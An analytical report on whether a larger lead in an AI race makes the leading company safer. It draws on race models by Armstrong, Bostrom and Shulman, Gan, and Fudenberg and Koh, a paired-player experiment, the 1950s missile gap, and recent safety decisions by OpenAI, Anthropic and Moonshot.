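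Google is the clearest case within one country of a company that leads in computing power but not in model rankings. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million at the end of 2025. Yet in June 2026 Google's best model was about six ECI points behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

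The comparison between laboratories is less certain. Google DeepMind used a little over two million H100s, slightly under half of Google's total. That is more than the average for the other three laboratories, but OpenAI alone could have had about as many.

Google's computing power at the end of 2025 was therefore a poor guide to its position in June but a better guide to its position in late October, when it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. We would expect this if computing power is an input that takes time to improve a company's models, though one company's rise could easily have other causes.

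The data do not support any order for unreleased models, whether American or Chinese.

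## In theory, does a larger lead buy more safety?

In the simplest formal model of an AI race, the leader does more safety work as its lead grows, until it is doing all the safety work there is to do. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, the size of a lead matters only relative to how much safety work slows a team down, and the lead that matters is usually the one over the nearest rival. Other models include followers that give up and leaders that hurry even when nobody can catch them.

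### The Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which represents how quickly it could finish without precautions. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

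A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capability levels, and the leader's level is *D* higher than the next team's. We can then derive the leader's safety in five steps.

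1. The follower wins only if its own safety is below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI would work safely.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*, because the leader's AI works safely with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*.
4. The follower gains nothing by overtaking if *s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)·*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.
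5. The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it chooses the highest safety that still deters the follower. That is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

For example, let *D* be 0.2 and *e* be 0.5, so that the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.4, and it would prefer that to the 0.3 it gets from losing.

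Two equally capable teams end up taking no safety precautions, because each can always win by being slightly less careful than the other. This result depends on the teams knowing how their capabilities compare. In the same model, teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, are always safer.

### How many months of lead are enough?

The lead, *D*, is in the same unit as safety, and complete safety uses up a lead of exactly 1. If complete safety takes *M* months and the leader is *m* months ahead, *D* is *m*/*M* and the leader's safety is *m*/(*e·M*), up to a maximum of 1. Complete safety therefore requires a lead of *e·M* months.

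Suppose complete safety takes six months and *e* is 0.5. A company one month ahead of its nearest competitor has a *D* of one sixth and chooses a safety of one third, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. If the company's only rival were a foreign one six months behind, *D* would be 1 and the company would choose complete safety, as it would with any lead of three months or more.

A company can have a short lead over one rival and a long lead over another at the same time. The shorter lead decides the outcome, because the leader has to deter every rival. In mid-2026, the leading American companies were weeks apart, while the best Chinese developer was about half a year behind. In this model, a policy that lengthened the American lead over China would not make the leading company safer if another American company was a month behind it.

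The time that safety work takes matters as much as the size of the lead. With *e* still at 0.5, a one-month lead allows complete safety if the work takes two months, but a safety level of only one sixth if it takes a year.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmities differ, only the follower's matters, and the leader's safety is the smallest value of *D*/*e* across its rivals. Suppose again that complete safety takes six months. A competitor two months behind with an enmity of 0.25 would allow complete safety. A foreign rival four months behind with an enmity of 1 would limit the leader to two thirds of complete safety, so the more distant rival sets the limit.

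Lower enmity can thus increase safety, as a longer lead can. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to a promise by every company to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. A company then has less to lose from a rival's win, because the winner keeps less. If companies pledge half the prize and rate the donated money at 0.4 on the enmity scale, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31. The one-month lead in the first example would then give a safety of 53 percent instead of 33.

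More teams usually mean more danger, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. If *n* teams have capabilities spread evenly at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, that gap averages *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. But once the gap is known, the number of teams no longer affects the risk, so a tenth company two years behind the leader would not change it.

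*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It gives another reason to worry about the number of firms, because when more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety.

### When does a follower give up?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and the leader always wins. Economists who study patents have modelled races in which rivals watch each other and adjust as they go. These models leave out disasters, and rivals go faster by spending more money, not by cutting safety. They are still relevant if a company goes faster by skipping safety work.

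*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race between two firms that must each complete a fixed number of research steps. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees what its rival did only after the period ends. The first to finish gets the patent and the other gets nothing. If not too many steps remain, the firms behave as follows.

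| Gap between the firms | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | goes fast | goes fast |
| One step | sometimes fast, sometimes slow | sometimes goes fast, sometimes drops out |
| Two steps or more | goes slowly | drops out |

A follower two steps behind drops out because, even if it takes two steps while the leader takes one, it is still one step behind, and that position is worth nothing on average. Once the follower drops out, the leader can finish at the slower pace. A follower one step behind has some hope, because it might draw level before the leader notices.

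The value of the patent affects only close races. When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader goes fast 60 percent of the time if the patent is worth five times the cost of a fast period, and 80 percent of the time if it is worth ten times that cost. A leader two steps ahead goes slowly in either case.

The size of lead that makes a follower quit depends on whether the follower can ever get in front. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if it can't, a tiny head start may be enough, even when the follower would have almost as good a chance as the leader of making the discovery first. If research goes through stages, a lucky breakthrough can put the follower ahead, so it may keep going. A lead in AI should therefore be less secure when progress comes from unpredictable new methods than when it comes from steadily adding chips.

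In models where luck plays a larger part, close races are also the most intense. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise finds that both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

AI companies differ from the racers in patent models because coming second in AI can be very profitable. Several companies have kept racing despite being months behind, as we would expect if they can sell what they build. They still put pressure on the leader at a distance where a patent racer would have quit. That may not last, since Askell and colleagues note that races with no finishing line tend to become monopolies.

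### What if safety costs speed all the way?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives safe developers a speed of 1 and unsafe ones a higher speed, *v*. (The paper calls this speed *s*, but here *s* stands for safety.) If *v* is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes in eight months the work that takes a safe one 12. It also runs a risk, *p*, of a setback in which it loses everything it has gained.

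When the prize is large and close, two thresholds for the risk *p* divide the possible races into three kinds. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe developers get it *v* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off safe if (1 − *p*)·*v* < 1, which is the same as *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. With *v* at 1.5, the risk must be above 33 percent.

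Each developer will choose safety only if the risk is much higher. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which averages to a quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That averages to three quarters, which is then multiplied by (1 − *p*)·*v*. Safety is therefore the better choice only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 78 percent when *v* is 1.5.

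Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that copy whoever is doing well. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour takes over even though it leaves the developers worse off. The range is wider with more than two teams in each race, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, so a rule against it would make them worse off. This doesn't count harm to anyone outside the race.

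This model doesn't include head starts, but we can use its speeds to work out how long a head start a safe leader would need to win. If the work takes *W* months at the safe speed, an unsafe rival needs *W*/*v* months, so the safe leader wins if its head start is more than *W*·(1 − 1/*v*) months. When *v* is 1.5, that is a third of *W*, or four months for a one-year project and a year for a three-year project.

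Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a fixed delay, so a six-month lead leaves time for the same amount of safety work however long the race is. If safety instead slows every month of work, a six-month lead could be enough in a one-year race but not in a three-year one. Testing a finished model before release is closer to a fixed delay, while giving part of a company's computing power to safety research for years is closer to an ongoing slowdown.

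### Gan's race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion to *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies ("labs") each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They spend another 5 percent on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

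When the labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. When a common rule gives every lab the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent.

Gan explains the difference through the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the danger. Delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). At the racing pace, *H* is 1.39, and another month of delay reduces it by 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month in Gan's units. If all three labs halved their research share, takeoff would last about 22 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 66 percent.

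A month of delay looks much less attractive to one lab than to all three together:

1. A lab that slows down alone makes only its own models safer. They account for a third of the danger, so it gets a third of 8.3 percent, or about 2.75 percent.
2. It loses 0.25 percent because its profits arrive a month later.
3. It loses another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. The cost is now also 2.75 percent, so the lab has no reason to slow down further.
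4. If all three slow down together, they get the full 8.3 percent and lose only the 0.25 percent, since one of them will win the prize whenever it comes. They keep slowing down until another month is worth only 0.25 percent.

In general, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

*N·r* + *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under the common rule the threshold is just *r*.

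The table compares these results with some of Gan's other cases. The 37 months in the third row come from putting the research share into Gan's formula for the length of takeoff.

| Case | Research share (%) | Takeoff (months) | Risk of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Three labs, each counts the full danger its research adds | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
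| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Two labs race | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Four or five labs race | 95 | 15 | 81 |

The contest for the prize and the shared danger make each other worse. Ending the contest alone cuts the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent, and making each lab count the full danger, with the contest still on, cuts it to 33 percent. The contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, an average of 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

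Adding labs makes each one race harder, even if none is ahead, because each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab adds danger of its own, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent set by the common rule, the other two labs cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk then falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

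Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed. The audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The risk would stay that high partly because the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

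These numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months are assumed rather than predicted. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The 69-month result depends on those choices. If takeoff at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would lengthen it to 84 months.

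Gan also does not test whether a larger lead increases safety, since the labs are identical and none starts ahead. But the formula for the prize allows a rough calculation of how a lead changes the gain from saving time. If a lab wins the prize with probability *q*, saving a month raises the value of its stake by *κ*·3*q*(1 − *q*)/(3*q* + 1). The 3s are there because the prize is worth three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway. For three evenly matched labs, *q* is one third, which gives the 2.5 percent above. A lab a year ahead of both rivals has a *q* of 0.55 and still gains 2.1 percent from each month it saves. At two years ahead, the gain is 1.3 percent.

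As a lab's lead grows, the pressure to hurry falls much more slowly in Gan's market model than in the Armstrong model, where a lead of a few months can remove it. In Gan's model, arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't decide who wins, because customers can switch later. So even a lab that is far ahead can gain by extending its lead.

Gan also finds a case in which no lab has a lead and all of them slow down. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, and all would choose the slow pace of the common rule. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, level teams take no precautions at all, because they can still win by cutting safety. A small lead is dangerous in these models because competitors can change it by going faster. Real publication would come with delays, leave some research secret and help foreign rivals, so it would remove only part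 of the temptation to speed up.

### Does a large lead make the leader careful?

The claim that a large lead ensures safety assumes that the leader will use its lead to be safer. Armstrong and colleagues build this into their model. *D*/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, and the leader chooses all of it because it has no other use for its lead. A real company might prefer to bring in revenue sooner or to extend its lead.

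A leader with no serious rival does whatever it would have done alone. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner of a race often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. In a patent race, this means going slowly to save money. In AI, it could mean going slowly for safety, or going fast because the product is valuable.

In Gan's model, a single lab would be as cautious as three labs under the common rule, since it would have nobody to take the prize from and would bear all the danger itself. But if safety research taught the labs nothing, each extra month would only add exposure to danger, and they wouldn't slow down even under the common rule. The labs also count only their own losses, and a company that ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else will accept more risk than the public would, however far ahead it is.

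*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim, because one of the two firms in its model can start ahead and can stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

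In the simplest version, the risk is a constant rate, *λ*, whenever capability is ahead of safety. What the firms do depends on two thresholds:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)·(*α* − *β*), racing pays so well that the firms can't sustain a slow pace together.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)·*α*, racing all the time is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.
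- Between the two, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

Neither threshold includes the size of the lead. The lead can affect when a leader stops, but so can the state of safety research. A leader whose AI is only slightly ahead of safety research may pause until that research or its rival catches up. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would forgo too much profit and existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

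In one of their examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly level with safety, and its rival has 0.10. The risk is between the two thresholds. If the leader expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it lets the rival catch up, and both then advance no faster than safety does. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 for each unit of the leader's initial profit rate, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although its lead is the same in both cases.

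## How do rivals behave when they believe they are behind?

Companies and governments act on the lead they think exists, which may differ from the real one. In theory, a follower that thinks it can still win has a reason to cut safety work, and a leader that feels secure has less reason to. An online experiment in 2026 tested this with human players. The results are weaker than the paper's title suggests, but players seemed to copy what their rivals had just done.

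### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average.

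Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules make an occasional unsafe choice very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safe. If the other player does too, each gets 50 points from the prize. If the other player chooses unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins all 100 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe round out of nine carries a setback risk of only 10 percent.

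Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, which stops researchers from choosing hypotheses to fit the data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a separate test of each player's taste for gambling to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent group later. The failed predictions prompted the exploratory analyses that produced the findings about falling behind, so a new experiment would have to confirm those findings.

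The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 65 percent.

The evidence on position is much less consistent. The analysis has two versions, which differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version and a fifth in the other. If position made no difference, a result at least that strong would turn up about 5 percent of the time in the first version and 11 percent in the second. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, toward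 more unsafe choices with a bigger lead.

Copying a rival can be sensible in this game. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy, which keeps both safe. At 10 and 60 percent, players do better by starting unsafe, and copying then keeps both unsafe.

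The experiment is modest evidence that one company's shortcut could prompt another's. It can't show how much competition itself adds to the danger, because every player had a rival. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies also have regulators, customers and reputations to consider, and far more time to think than the players had.

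The players also always knew who was ahead, because they could see each other's moves and progress. An AI company sees its rivals' released models but little of their safety work, so it may take a shortcut because it wrongly believes a rival has taken it.

### Can ignorance make a race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other. In their model, precautions slow a team down and the fastest team wins. They compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

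The table applies their formulas to two pairs of teams. A team gives up one unit of capability to be completely safe. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds if a rival wins safely.

| Risk of disaster with two teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities vary widely (*μ* = 4), high enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
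| Capabilities vary little (*μ* = 0.5), moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, capabilities vary so much that a small cut in safety would rarely change the winner, so teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take every precaution. If each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team cuts safety, and it usually loses to a stronger and more careful one. A disaster therefore requires both teams to be weak. If each team knows both capabilities, even a strong leader cuts safety when the follower is close behind. The risk of disaster is then higher, because two teams are close together more often than they are both weak.

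In the second row, both teams have little capability compared with what they would give up for safety. A team that knows only its own capability therefore cuts safety deeply. If it also knows its rival's capability, it sometimes finds that it has a comfortable lead and can be more careful, so in this case the extra knowledge lowers the risk.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. The team with the better performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, no longer wins every time. If it is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

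1 / (1 + exp(−*m*·*d*)),

where *m* is how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the team in front always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous only if small leads are decisive. In one of their examples, if complete safety takes six months and both teams take equal precautions, the threshold is a 73 percent chance of winning for a team one month ahead. If a month's lead gives a smaller chance than that, the teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities, because close rivals gain little by cutting safety and distant rivals learn that they don't need to cut it.

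Whether publishing capabilities makes an AI race safer depends on what the winner gains. A company that releases a model a month after its rival can still sell it, so a small lead in today's market isn't very decisive. If the first company to automate AI research could keep everyone else from catching up, a month's lead might matter a great deal, and news that a rival was close could do more harm.

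Rivals' behavior also depends on how hostile they are. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A large lead may therefore fail to calm a government that thinks losing would be a catastrophe.

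### Why does secrecy make slowing down harder?

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because two firms that would both like to slow down can't check on each other. In their model, firms can go at full speed, set at 1, or keep pace with safety research, which advances at a slower speed, *g*. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay of *L*, a firm that secretly speeds up is (1 − *g*)·*L* ahead by the time its rival finds out. If safety research advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is three months' work at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

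The effect of the delay depends on the level of danger. If the danger is low, the firms race even when they can see everything. If it is high enough, both can keep to the slow pace however long the delay, because neither gains by getting ahead of safety research. At levels in between, they can keep to the slow pace only if the delay is short. With a constant danger and the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, raising the danger by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the longest workable delay about seven times longer.

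Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the firms in their model choose repeatedly. Each firm can therefore slow down on the understanding that it will speed up again if the other cheats, though this works only if the firms can detect cheating. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning about a rival only shows them how much they could gain by cutting safety.

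The kind of information therefore matters as well as the amount. A ranking of finished models shows which companies are close to each other, which could encourage a dangerous sprint. An evaluator working inside each company could report whether that company was still developing at the agreed speed, which is what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know.

Even that kind of monitoring can backfire at first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop permanently and face danger only from further development. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other continues unaware. Both may therefore race until disaster, even though each would have stopped if the other had.

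The same model includes trust, meaning how likely a firm thinks its rival is to be willing to stop. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or never stop. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and neither wants to go first. Only much faster detection makes an early stop workable again.

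### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), although the United States had more. The scare began with Soviet missile tests in the summer of 1957 and the launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

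American estimates fell as the evidence improved:

| Date of estimate | Estimated number of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers probable by mid-1961 |
| Mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers, "probably too high" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

The first two figures and the last come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which says even the last was somewhat high. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate, and the mid-1961 figure comes from another document in the State Department collection. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives a different account of the first estimate, with 500 as the Air Force's figure for 1960 and 100 as the CIA's.

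The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association. Emery-Xu and colleagues count four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones in 1961. The forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles was at least 35 times the 1961 Soviet total.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. They could not watch most of the country, so they decided that finding no evidence of missile bases did not mean there were none. They relied instead on what they thought the Soviet Union could build and would want to build. In fact, it had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. British analysts, who had much the same evidence but made different assumptions, came closer to the truth.

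Public debate made the error worse by comparing unlike figures. The Arms Control Association notes that early estimates counted the missiles the Soviet Union could build, while the American figures counted those the United States planned to build. The Defense Department didn't start using estimates of what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960.

The supposed missile gap became an argument for spending. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* called for the United States to push two new missiles, Minuteman and Polaris, as fast as money allowed. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, said "we are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival" (quoted in Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*). In January 1961, ten days after becoming president, he announced that he had ordered faster work on Polaris and on "our entire missile program". The order brought Polaris forward by nine to ten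 months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1961).

It is harder to say how much of the spending came from the mistake. A spy satellite had begun to narrow the uncertainty in August 1960, as Day writes in *Of myths and missiles*, and by September 1961 the official estimate was close to the truth. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Kennedy also said in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) that he had asked for a reappraisal of the country's whole defence strategy. The false belief probably made the build-up start faster, but the build-up continued for years after the belief was corrected.

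The case is about spending, and it doesn't show that anyone cut safety work. It does show that a follower's bluff can backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped the Americans would give up the race if they thought they were far behind. But he made claims without showing them the missiles, and they concluded they had to hurry.

An AI lead may be easier to misjudge than a missile lead, and satellites can't show who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI can't be counted as missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore easily disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American rush to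 build it first could prompt China to start racing.

### How have companies behaved when ahead and behind?

If leaders could afford caution and followers could not, companies' safety decisions should follow their position. Three well-known decisions fit this pattern poorly.

In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. The article's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI was among the leaders at the time, so a company can feel such pressure without being behind, and seeing others get close may be enough to cause it.

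OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, since a computer can run in a day what once took people weeks. More frequent releases also mean smaller changes between models, which may need less testing each time. But automated tests mostly check for dangers somebody has already thought of, and some of the time saved comes from cutting the slow exploration that finds new ones. The number of days spent testing can't by itself show how much safety OpenAI gave up.

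Anthropic was probably in the lead when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, which seems to fit the theory better. But OpenAI drew level 16 days later, and Anthropic waited another 47 days before selling a model of about the same level to the public, so it held back for longer without a clear lead than with one.

Anthropic also gave up less by holding back than it might seem. It released two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while the public waited for this one, and a company with nothing else to sell might have decided differently. A limited release also needs fewer chips, gives rivals less chance to train on the model's answers, and advertises how powerful the model is. None of this shows that Anthropic's worry about hacking was false, and the partners used the delay to find vulnerabilities.

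Moonshot's decision goes against the theory. In October 2026, although it was behind the American leaders, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. A company that cared only about catching up would not have accepted the lower performance that followed. According to The Next Web, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, so its failure rate doubled.

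Moonshot did sacrifice something, but its previous model had scored 33 percent, so the company still kept about five sixths of the improvement. Most customers don't buy a model to attack networks, and K3.1 Pro was the best model on one coding test. Moonshot also had a practical reason to change the training itself. Once it published the model's weights, it could not take them back, and users could remove safeguards added after training. It may also have wanted to avoid restrictions abroad, since Anthropic had just criticised the weak safeguards on another Chinese model.

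After the change, K3.1 Pro still did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated network attacks, so it was not harmless.

In all three cases, how much caution would hurt the company's business explains its behavior better than whether it was ahead or behind. More weeks of testing would have delayed everything OpenAI hoped to earn from a new model. Anthropic held back one model while selling others, and Moonshot weakened one skill that few of its customers needed. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and each company had other reasons for what it did. But they are reason not to assume that a follower will always cut back on safety or that a leader will always use its lead to be careful.

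### Who gains from calling the gap large or small?

Estimates of a gap often come from people with an interest in its size. In 1960, the Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile budget, predicted 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961. The CIA predicted 150, and the Army and Navy predicted 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Kennedy's party also gained, because the gap let it attack the government as weak. The Arms Control Association says it is hard to be sure of anyone's motives.

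Even the lowest of the three estimates was more than ten times the true number, so discounting the Air Force's figure because of its interests would not have given the right answer. The agencies all lacked the same evidence, and that mattered more than their interests.

Anthropic has an interest in how people see the Chinese threat, because it competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls on chips. On 15 July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Such a figure suits a company arguing for controls, because a lead of that size is worth protecting but could still be lost.

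The figure was still reasonable. Chhabra called it an average across models. It agrees with Epoch AI's long-run average and with the fitted trends on the ECI, though the Artificial Analysis index gave a much smaller gap. The figure was out of date for the newest models within a day, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

There is less evidence for Chhabra's other claim, that the lead could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not trained their models on the outputs of American ones. He said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them do this. The number of closures shows how often people tried, but not how many months they saved. To estimate that, someone would have to work out how well the Chinese models would have done without the copied outputs.

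A company can also use a lead to argue for slowing down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the whole industry to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear government action would mainly protect the companies already ahead. That fear is reasonable, because a rule that slowed everyone could help today's leaders stay ahead. But the leaders' estimate of the gap could still be right, and companies that oppose such a rule also have a stake in the outcome.

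Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. Light regulation at home and restrictions on China would help Meta whatever the size of the American lead.

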